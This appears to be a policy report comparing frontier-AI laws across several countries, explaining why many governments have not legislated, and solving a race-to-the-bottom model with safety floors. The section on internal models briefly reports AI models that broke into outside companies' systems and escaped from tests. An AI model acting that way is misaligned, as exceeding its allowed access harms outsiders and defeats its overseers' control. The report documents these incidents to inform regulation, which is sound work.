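South Korea's AI Basic Act places separate duties on developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Comparitech reports a maximum fine of just over $20,000, about 2% of California's limit for one violation, so the ministry's power to suspend a service matters more than the fine.

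China has no comparable computing threshold. Chee reports that a service must register with the authorities before its public launch if regulators think it could shape public opinion or mobilise society. Developers must obtain training data lawfully and may use personal information only with consent. They must label AI-generated content and prevent the model from producing prohibited material, including terrorism, pornography, false information and anything that endangers national security. Companion chatbots must also remind users that they are not talking to a real person and impose breaks to prevent addiction.

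China's 2023 measures on generative AI set no fines of their own and refer to older laws for penalties. Of these, the personal information law allows the largest fine, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Regulators can also suspend a service.

None of the Chinese duties that Chee lists requires a developer to find out whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control. The duties strictly limit what a chatbot may say and how it treats children. These are real safety issues, but they differ from those in the Californian law.

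### One model in five places

Suppose a US company with $10 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in all five places in February 2027. Its main duties would be as follows.

| Place | Before or at release | After release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission; appoint a representative; test the model and reduce systemic risks; write documentation; publish a summary of training data | Keep reducing risks; report serious incidents; answer the AI Office and let it test the model | 3% of turnover, here $300 million |
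| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a transparency report; send summaries of risks from internal use | Report critical incidents within 15 days; review the framework yearly; keep sending the summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California; also file an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; renew the statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
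| South Korea | Appoint a representative; assess and reduce risks | Monitor and respond to incidents; submit results to the ministry | Just over $20,000 |
| China | Register the service; obtain training data lawfully | Label AI content; block prohibited material; protect minors | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue, for breaches of personal data law |

A company could probably use one good set of safety tests for the EU, both US states and South Korea, so the combined burden is smaller than it appears in the table.

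The company would avoid many of these duties if it were a little smaller. If its model had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would fall below the US and South Korean thresholds. Of the four laws with a training-compute threshold, only the EU's would still impose frontier duties. If the company had $300 million in revenue, it would not have to publish a safety framework in either US state.

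The maximum penalties also differ greatly. With revenue of $10 billion a year, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum for a single violation, in less than an hour. Postponing a launch would cost it far more. The EU's maximum equals about 11 days of revenue.

### Which duties could stop a release

Only China requires a company to complete a regulatory procedure for the service itself before releasing it to the public. A developer that fails to register may not launch, however safe its model is.

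The EU doesn't require approval before a model is released, but releasing one without addressing its systemic risks breaks the law. The AI Office can then order safeguards or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools. He added that a company might escape them by announcing that it has fixed the problem, or shut down the model and switched to another. South Korea's suspension power has a similar weakness, because the ministry can use it only once a service exists.

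California can't block a release. SB 53 allows a company to release a model that failed the company's safety tests if it publishes the results honestly and has not promised in its framework to withhold such a model. If it has made that promise, the release would violate SB 53 and could bring a fine of up to $1 million. Other law, such as negligence, might still apply.

New York's act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement. This requirement is administrative, and a company meets it if it names its owners and contacts accurately and pays its share, regardless of what its model can do.

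### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Such a model can still harm outsiders. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which found that a model reserved for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

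The EU Act fits these cases badly because legislators designed it for products placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this exemption as covering the training of a base model and later work to improve it. The Commission, however, told Soares's publication that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." The two positions can both hold if the company eventually sells the model, since its duties could then extend back to the training, but they conflict if it never does.

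Under European Commission guidelines, some internal uses of a model count as placing it on the market. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, this applies when the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* explains that a financial company whose staff use its own model to prepare investment advice is covered, because the advice reaches clients, while a company whose model helps employees draft internal reports is not.

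Using an AI model to help engineers build the company's next model falls somewhere between those examples, and may be the internal use that matters most for safety. Apollo Research found at least four readings of the Act that could cover internal deployment, but a company facing a fine would have good grounds to contest them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the same uncertainty about models that escape from tests.

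A victim's claim for compensation could run into a similar problem. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that this raises the question whether a developer should escape liability simply because it did not want the model to get out, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it.

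California and New York address internal use more clearly than the EU does. Both states require large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send officials a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but those in New York need the regulator's agreement. Both states exempt the summaries from public records laws, so outsiders will not see them. Developers also don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they never release.

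Academic research is mostly outside these rules. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and the EU exempts research before release by both universities and companies. Few universities could afford to train a model above the thresholds, so the exemption for companies' own research matters more.

### Military and police use

Comparitech counts 33 countries as having comprehensive AI law. Twenty-nine of them have military and police exemptions, and these appear to be the 27 EU states, South Korea and Vietnam.

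The exemptions differ in breadth. South Korea's act does not apply to AI developed and used "solely for purposes of national defense or national security." The EU's AI Act still applies to police, but it lets them scan faces in public places in real time, which it otherwise bans, to find missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or identify suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need authorisation first, but in an urgent case they can start scanning and apply within 24 hours. They must also register the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights.

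Vietnam sets no such conditions in its AI law, which does not cover security uses. Authorities in Hanoi are installing hundreds of facial recognition cameras that alert command centres when they detect a wanted person. Even a legal ban may not prevent this kind of surveillance. Kazakhstan forbids AI that profiles people by sensitive characteristics, yet Comparitech cites reports that the authorities there use facial recognition to monitor activists and dissidents.

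These exemptions mostly concern the users of AI, and frontier developers still have some duties. A company that sells a general-purpose model to both the public and an army must still meet the EU's requirements for the model it sells to the public. SB 53 defers more to the federal government, excluding its lawful activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the US military lawfully used a Californian model and caused a disaster, the risk of that disaster would fall outside the Californian law.

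### The concentration of computing power

The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to *AI explained*, Dickinson's summary of the United Nations panel's report. One objection to worrying about the missing laws is therefore that only these two governments' laws may matter.

This is largely correct for training, and it makes the gaps in US law more serious. The United States has three-quarters of the computing power but no national law on frontier developers. Its strongest requirements come from two states, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

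Other governments can still set conditions for entering their markets, as the EU does. How much this achieves depends on the size of the market. A company earning $2 billion a year in Europe would have a strong reason to do the required tests, but a company earning $5 million a year in a small country might leave rather than do separate tests for that country. Small countries could gain more influence by adopting a common law, as EU members did.

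Even the regulators of a large market have limited power over training in other countries. The EU can keep a model away from European customers, but the developer could continue to train and use it in Texas.

Countries that host data centres have a more direct form of control, because data centres need land, electricity and permits. New York's act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A Californian company running its model on servers in New York would come under the act, and a national government could pass a law with the same reach. Such a law would have little effect for now, because all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 10% of AI computing power, and a company might be able to move its work to another site. If developers build more of their data centres abroad, the host countries' laws will matter more.

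The objection is weakest on deployment. Suppose a Kenyan benefits agency uses an American model to assess claims, and the model wrongly rejects 10,000 of them. The harm would be serious but far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and the developer might have followed every Californian rule. Only Kenyan law could require the agency to test the system first, or give claimants a right to have a person review the decision. Dickinson reports that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. Their governments could at least refuse to buy a system until the supplier provides its test results and allows an independent examination.

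## Why most governments have not legislated

Governments seldom explain why they have not passed a law, so most of the evidence comes from their strategies, their speeches and the history of failed bills. Several causes can also apply to the same country. At the start of 2025, for example, Canada had a badly drafted AI bill, a prime minister about to resign and a market that few foreign developers depend on.

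### Too few experts

To regulate frontier developers, a government needs officials who can tell whether a model is dangerous. According to the United Nations panel, most countries lack such officials, including many advanced economies. The specialists, computers and test data are mostly in the countries that build AI. The panel also says that by the time governments have the evidence they need to make good decisions, it may be too late to act.

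The panel documents this shortage but does not claim that it stopped any government from legislating. A comparison of countries suggests that it is only part of the explanation. Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed comprehensive AI laws without a frontier industry to learn from. The United Kingdom has no comprehensive AI law, although it set up an institute in 2023 that tests leading models. Many useful rules also need no frontier expertise. For example, an official who does not know how hiring software works can still check whether an employer told applicants that the software would rank them.

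Expertise probably matters more for enforcement. In December 2025 the Brazilian government proposed making the national data protection authority the AI regulator for areas that no other agency covers. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital laws, the authority could issue binding rules on incident reports and impact assessments. The authority is still learning how to do this work. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes its "sandbox", where it supervises three companies testing AI products that manage railways, support doctors and protect AI agents from attack. One early finding was that the companies needed to communicate better with the university centre involved.

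### Doubts about binding foreign companies

Countries that import their AI may doubt that they could make foreign developers obey their laws. Stevenson and da Mota make this case for Canada in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. Canada's population of about 41 million is too small to give it the market power of the EU or China, so a separate Canadian law would mainly burden Canadian companies. About 85% of the country's technology firms have fewer than ten employees and no compliance team.

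Stevenson and da Mota would prefer Canada to negotiate mutual recognition, so that a safety assessment from one country counts in another. This would help exporters, but it would not protect Canadians whose job applications are wrongly rejected by a domestic company's software. Stevenson and da Mota accept that banking, telecommunications and government use of AI need Canadian rules.

Canada has tested its power over foreign technology companies, though not on AI. Its Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, which it could do without losing its Canadian advertisers. An AI developer that withdrew its chatbot would lose all the chatbot's Canadian revenue, so it would have a stronger reason to comply than Meta did.

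South Korea's example also suggests that a country can legislate without a giant market. The country has about 52 million people, not many more than Canada, and its act covers large foreign companies. But nobody can know during the grace period how foreign developers would respond to a serious order.

A government may also fear US retaliation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes President Trump as pressing allies to loosen their rules. *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reports that US trade pressure grew while the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, considered a bill to give the antitrust agency power over the largest platforms. The Chamber passed the bill anyway in early December 2026. *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that it could cover Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, and that the Senate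 decides next. Because the deputies passed this bill despite US pressure, that pressure alone is unlikely to explain why they have not voted on AI.

Governments that depend on imported models also worry about losing access to them. In 2026, the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to advanced models, which prompted calls in India to speed up work on domestic AI.

### The argument that existing law is enough

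Some governments with plenty of expertise have decided against a general AI law. Singapore combines voluntary frameworks with testing tools and rules for particular sectors, as Oweke describes. India plans new coordinating bodies, including a safety institute, but leaves binding rules to existing law. In its 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, and warned that "rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation.

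Governments that have not legislated reason that fraud is illegal whether a person or a program commits it, and that existing regulators know their industries. Regulators can also revise guidance within weeks, while a statute may take years to amend.

Brazil's Congress has not finished its AI bill, but the country's regulators have written binding AI rules of their own. Since August 2026, a resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine has required doctors to keep the final say over diagnosis and treatment, and has banned AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. The telecommunications regulator made eight principles binding in 2025, including non-discrimination and transparency.

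These rules cover only what each regulator has authority over. A medical council can discipline a doctor who lets a chatbot deliver a cancer diagnosis, but it cannot require the chatbot's developer to test the model. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may have no sector regulator at all.

Existing law therefore works reasonably well for hospitals, banks and telephone companies but poorly for frontier developers. The British government seemed to accept this in July 2024, when it promised legislation on developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

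### Brazil's postponed bill

Brazil's Bill 2338 would sort AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024, and it then went to a special committee in the Chamber of Deputies.

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed a timetable with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text. Ribeiro was to present a final report on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber was to vote on 27 May, but neither happened. In June, Motta said that deputies were still drafting and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal*).

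The talks with the Senate matter because the bill must go back there for another vote if the Chamber makes significant changes, according to *Brazil's AI Act* by the law firm Barbieri Advogados. A deputy who fights for a disputed clause could see senators remove it a few months later. The firm expected that the bill would probably slip to 2027 if it missed the window before the elections.

TozziniFreire blames political deadlock, the election calendar and a lack of consensus on sensitive clauses. The copyright provisions are probably among those clauses. According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), the bill would make AI developers pay rights holders, a requirement that sets publishers and artists against technology companies. This dispute could block the bill even if deputies agreed on all of its safety duties.

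Fear of losing investment also plays a part. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) covers an August hearing at which Sérgio Branco, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, urged legislators to keep Brazil competitive and not discourage companies from developing models there. Branco also asked for more transparency about training data, so he was not opposing regulation as such.

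Narrower bills have done better. In June 2026, while Brazil's general AI bill was stuck, legislators advanced a consumer protection bill that would make companies disclose their use of AI, check for bias and let people have a human review automated decisions (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth*). A bill on consumer decisions provokes less opposition than a general bill, which gives every affected industry a reason to lobby.

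### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, in a bill that also contained two privacy acts. The AI act would have required those who build or operate "high-impact" AI to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information. Breaches could have led to fines or criminal charges.

*The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) attributes the bill's failure largely to how the government wrote it. Officials drafted it mostly in private with selected industry representatives. Its requirements were vague, and the proposed commissioner would not have been independent. A parliamentary committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs, many of them critical. Labour unions thought the bill did too little for workers, and the Assembly of First Nations warned of a lawsuit because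 the government had not consulted Indigenous peoples. The government proposed amendments in November 2023, but they did not satisfy the critics.

The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended, which cancelled all unfinished bills. It had already spent two and a half years in Parliament by then. The Liberal Party, which had written the bill, won the next election and could have reintroduced it but did not, so its failure was not only a matter of bad luck.

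*Sixteen Months After AIDA Died* (Hamamoto, 2026) found no successor to AIDA by May 2026, and reports that the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, summed up the government's approach as "light, tight, right". In June the government published a strategy called AI for All, and the first of its six pillars is protecting Canadians (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026, *Canada's AI for All Strategy*). Critics said the strategy lacked teeth, and Prime Minister Mark Carney promised legislation within weeks to protect children (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens*). Like Brazil, Canada seems to be moving towards laws on particular harms.

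Canadian provinces have filled part of the gap in federal law. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* gives Ontario's Bill 194 as an example. But a foreign developer can avoid a provincial law by leaving the market, as it can with a small country's law, and it has even less to lose by leaving Ontario than by leaving Canada.

### How countries compete by loosening rules

A government with the expertise, power and votes to pass a law may still hold back for fear that investment will go elsewhere. A simple model shows how this fear can leave every country worse off.

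Suppose two similar countries, A and B, each choose strict or loose rules for AI developers. If both choose strict rules, each gets a benefit of 4. If only one chooses loose rules, investment worth 3 moves to it from the other. Each country with loose rules also causes accidents that reduce each country's benefit by 2, because harm from AI crosses borders.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
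| **A is strict** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **A is loose** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B is strict, A gets 5 by being loose and 4 by being strict. If B is loose, A gets 0 by being loose and −1 by being strict. Loose rules are better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both choose loose rules and get 0, although each would get 4 if both were strict.

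The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The investment gained outweighs the harm at home.** Here a country gains 3 and suffers 2. If loose rules attracted investment worth only 1, a country that loosened alone would get 3 instead of 4, and both would stay strict.
- **Companies move to wherever the rules are loosest.** In practice they also need engineers, electricity and investors.
- **Moving frees a company from the rules.** A developer that moved from Paris to Texas would still have to follow the EU's AI Act for European customers. Rules on training or data centres are easier to escape.
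- **Strict rules prevent harm.** If they produce only paperwork, both countries can drop them and lose nothing.
- **Governments choose once and cannot make a deal.** Suppose instead that they choose every year, and that if one loosens, the other does the same for good. The first to loosen would gain 1 in the first year and lose 4 in every later year. A government that looked past the next election would stay strict.

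A government may also relax its rules for reasons unrelated to competition, for example because nobody is ready to apply them.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU had both kinds of motive for postponing its high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus moved the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

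When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited a "lack of harmonised standards" and member states' slowness in naming authorities. Both problems were real, and companies would otherwise have had to comply without detailed guidance.

The Commission also gave a competitive reason. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said European companies were "often held back by layers of rigid rules." The Commission expected the wider package of digital reforms to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That April, it had published an action plan to make Europe a global leader in AI, which Abiri cites as an example of the same competitive thinking.

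The details help show which motives were at work. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were ready, and by the new dates at the latest, which fits the technical explanation. But it also proposed extending some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, which late standards do not explain. EU legislators also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which a government interested only in attracting developers would have no reason to do.

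The Omnibus is weak evidence of a race to the bottom on frontier safety, because it left the duties for models with systemic risk in place. Job applicants and borrowers lose most from its delay, because they must wait longer for protection against faulty high-risk systems.

### The US order against state laws

The United States cites competition more openly. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

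A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. Besides the Justice Department's court challenges, the order tells the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws that the department considers onerous. States with such laws may lose some federal broadband money. The order also asks for a proposal to Congress, which can override state laws.

Trump also argued that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some state laws regulate companies outside the state, and that some force ideological bias into AI models. He gave Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of the last.

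A strict national law would resolve the reasonable complaint about fifty sets of rules as well as a weak law would. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" framework, so uniformity cannot be the only aim. The complaint about bias is a domestic political dispute and has little to do with foreign competition. The order also exempts some subjects, including child safety, from the national law it proposes.

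In May 2025 the House of Representatives had already passed a bill containing a stronger measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill.

China's regulators can require a chatbot to be registered before its launch, so China is an odd rival to cite in support of loose rules. American officials hoped to gain an advantage over a stricter country, not to match a looser one. The model also predicts this, because in it a country benefits from loose rules even when its rival is strict.

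### Would looser rules bring a lasting lead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the American belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief depends on three false promises.

Supporters of cutting AI safety rules promise a lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security. A lead won this way may not last long, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies, and cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also expects weaker oversight to make every country less secure, exposing it first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological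 weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

In the model's terms, Abiri argues that the investment or advantage from loose rules is worth much less than 3, and that the harm is greater than 2. If that is right, each country would gain by keeping strict rules even if the other did not.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." Rules can reduce the number of products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the EU's privacy law took effect, and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. That fall is large enough to take seriously, even though some of the lost apps may have been worthless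 or intrusive.

A short lead could also be valuable. If AI speeds up research on the next generation of AI, a country six months ahead may use that time to extend its lead. The narrowing gap is evidence against this, but the effect might appear only once AI does most of the research.

Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's argument, because if Chinese developers can match an American model within months, they can match its dangerous abilities too, and a strict American law would not stop them. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger support for shared rules than for one country acting alone.

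Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. This fits poorly with AI, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which has no national law on frontier developers. But this does not show that light rules produced the American lead. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to fragmented markets, scarce capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent.

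Both sides are partly right, because they tend to have different rules in mind. A compliance lawyer may cost a nine-person start-up a tenth of its budget, while a $20 million testing programme would cost a frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue only 0.2% of that revenue. The case for light rules is much stronger for the start-up, and laws such as California's already place their heaviest duties only on very large companies.

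### Do companies leave or withhold products?

Companies have often threatened to leave strict markets, and have sometimes withheld AI products from them. Four European cases are well known.

| Company and date | What it did | Law at issue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the privacy regulator | EU privacy law | Restored it after about four weeks, with new privacy notices and age checks |
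| OpenAI, May 2023 | Said it might leave the EU | Draft AI Act | Its chief executive said within days that it had no plans to leave |
| Apple, June 2024 | Held back its new AI features in the EU | Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | Released them on iPhones there in April 2025 |
| Meta, July 2024 | Said it would not release a model that handles images and text in the EU | Mainly privacy law | Kept European developers out of its licences for later models of this kind |

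These cases show that companies do withhold products and that Europeans may wait months for them. But only OpenAI's threat in May 2023 was about the AI Act, and OpenAI stayed. The only reasons given are also the companies' own, and a company that needs more time to finish a product, or wants to weaken a law, has an incentive to blame regulation.

Evidence that companies move their offices because of AI law is even weaker. Stevenson and da Mota cite a study of nearly 3,000 venture-backed start-ups that Canadians founded between 2015 and 2024. Of the high-potential ones launched in 2024, only a third still had their headquarters in Canada. Stevenson and da Mota partly blame the cost of complying with different countries' rules. But Canada had no AI law for these founders to escape, and access to American investors and customers could explain the moves just as well.

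If Meta withholds a model from Europe, European developers lose access to it and will complain. If a developer moves its laboratory abroad, the country also loses jobs and tax revenue. The evidence supports the fear that companies will withhold products much better than the fear that they will move.

### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect works against a race to the bottom. Bradford, who named it in 2012, also uses the term for cases in which other governments copy EU laws.

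There is good evidence that countries copy EU law. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan rank AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and Brazil's AI bill would too. Brazilian legislators also borrow from the EU on other subjects. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026) reports that the platform bill the Chamber of Deputies passed in December 2026 resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act and faces resistance from American technology companies.

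Laws modelled on the EU's are usually weaker. South Korea's maximum fine, for example, is a tiny fraction of the EU's. A country can therefore be counted as influenced by the EU even if its law does little to change how a large developer behaves.

Companies' behaviour is harder to judge. Bradford argues that they adopt EU rules worldwide only when the EU market is too valuable to leave, regulators can enforce the rules, and keeping separate versions of a product costs more than using one version everywhere.

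Safety testing meets the last condition well, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe has also tested it for customers in Kenya, who use the same model. Rights for individuals meet it badly, since a bank can explain its loan decisions to customers in Spain and refuse to explain them in Kenya at almost no extra cost. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be weakest for the decisions that importing countries' own banks, employers and ministries make with AI, which is where those countries most need protection.

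The EU's delay makes the Brussels effect harder to observe, since companies have no high-risk duties to apply worldwide until December 2027. Meanwhile, the United States is pressing its allies to deregulate, which Brian Chen, cited by Abiri, calls the "Washington effect". Abiri also cites a forecast by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold that countries will end up with mostly separate AI rules that occasionally converge. Brazil will be an early test of that forecast, because its incoming Congress will inherit both a European-style AI bill and a trade dispute with Washington.

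## How rivalry lowers safety effort when no rule sets a minimum

AI developers can face the same problem as governments that loosen their rules to attract investment. Every developer may want the whole industry to take care, yet each gains by taking slightly less care than its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this argument as a mathematical model that economists still cite in 2026. The model can be solved by hand, and adding a minimum safety level takes one more step.

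### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that it fits not only human extinction but also a very costly accident from which society eventually recovers.

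A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The follower would then win, with a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower gets (1 − e)s. The follower stops undercutting when these payoffs are equal:

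s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This is the highest level at which it still wins the race, and a lower level would add risk without helping it win.

In a hypothetical race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if both teams began at complete safety, the leader would win and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could win by lowering its safety to just below 0.8, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.8. The leader could retake first place with a small cut of its own, and both would keep cutting until the leader was at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. The follower would then have no reason to go lower, because it would get 0.2 if it won and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it let the leader win. The leader would win, with a 60% risk of disaster.

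As a result, the leader ends up with 0.4 instead of the 1 it would have had at complete safety, and the follower ends up with 0.2 instead of 0.5. A rule that held both teams to complete safety would have left both better off, even the one that was going to lose anyway.

Under this formula, a race is more dangerous when the lead is small or enmity is high. If the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If instead the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share very large profits from AI, would lower enmity by making defeat less harmful to the loser.

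### Adding a safety floor

The model in the original paper has no regulator. Suppose a regulator now forbids a team from choosing a safety level below some minimum, while the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Floor of 0.5 on both teams | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| Floor of 0.5 on the follower only | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
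| Floor of 0.5 on the leader only | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
| Floor of 0.7 on the leader only | Follower | 0.5 | 50% |

A minimum safety effort of 0.5 for both teams halves the risk because it restrains the follower. The follower can no longer undercut the leader by going below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.7, more than the law requires, and still finish first. Applying the minimum to the follower alone has the same effect. A minimum of 0.2 or less would change nothing, because the follower was already at 0.2.

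Applying the same minimum to the leader alone raises the risk from 60% to 70% and lets the less capable team win. The leader cannot go below a safety level of 0.5, so the follower wins with a level just under 0.3. The follower prefers this to holding back, which would give it a payoff of only 0.25.

In this example, a floor on the leader alone increases the risk if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and reduces it if it is above 0.6. If the leader must choose at least 0.7, for instance, the follower can win at just under 0.5 and has no reason to take a bigger risk. The leader's payoff is 0.4 without a rule, 0.15 with a floor of 0.5, and 0.25 with a floor of 0.7, so it would oppose either floor.

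*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a similar problem in a supply chain where one company develops a general-purpose AI model and specialist companies adapt it. The paper's analysis also includes a regulator that can set a separate minimum safety level for each kind of company.

National AI laws can create one-sided floors of this kind. If the United States set a moderate floor and a Chinese developer was close behind, the model would support the common American worry that regulation would let a less careful rival win. But the worry depends on the rival being close. With a lead of 0.5 in the same example, the leader would choose complete safety anyway and would still win under any floor. In the model, Americans also have a reason to welcome strict Chinese rules, since a floor on the follower lets the leader slow down.

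Even within a country, a minimum safety standard can apply to some competitors and not others. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so a smaller company close to the frontier would not have to meet the minimum that applied to the leader. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a minimum for both American and Chinese companies, because it covers those that sell in Europe.

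However, none of these laws sets a numerical minimum like 0.5, and California lets each company weaken its own safety framework. A minimum would not reassure the leader if the follower could lower it at will.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when there are more than two teams and when teams know less about one another. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more often skill decides the race and the less a team gains by cutting safety. When µ is low, a careless team can easily beat a more capable one.

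Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1, its maximum.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When all teams know each other's capability, this is because the gap between the top two tends to be smaller in a larger field. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks with safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

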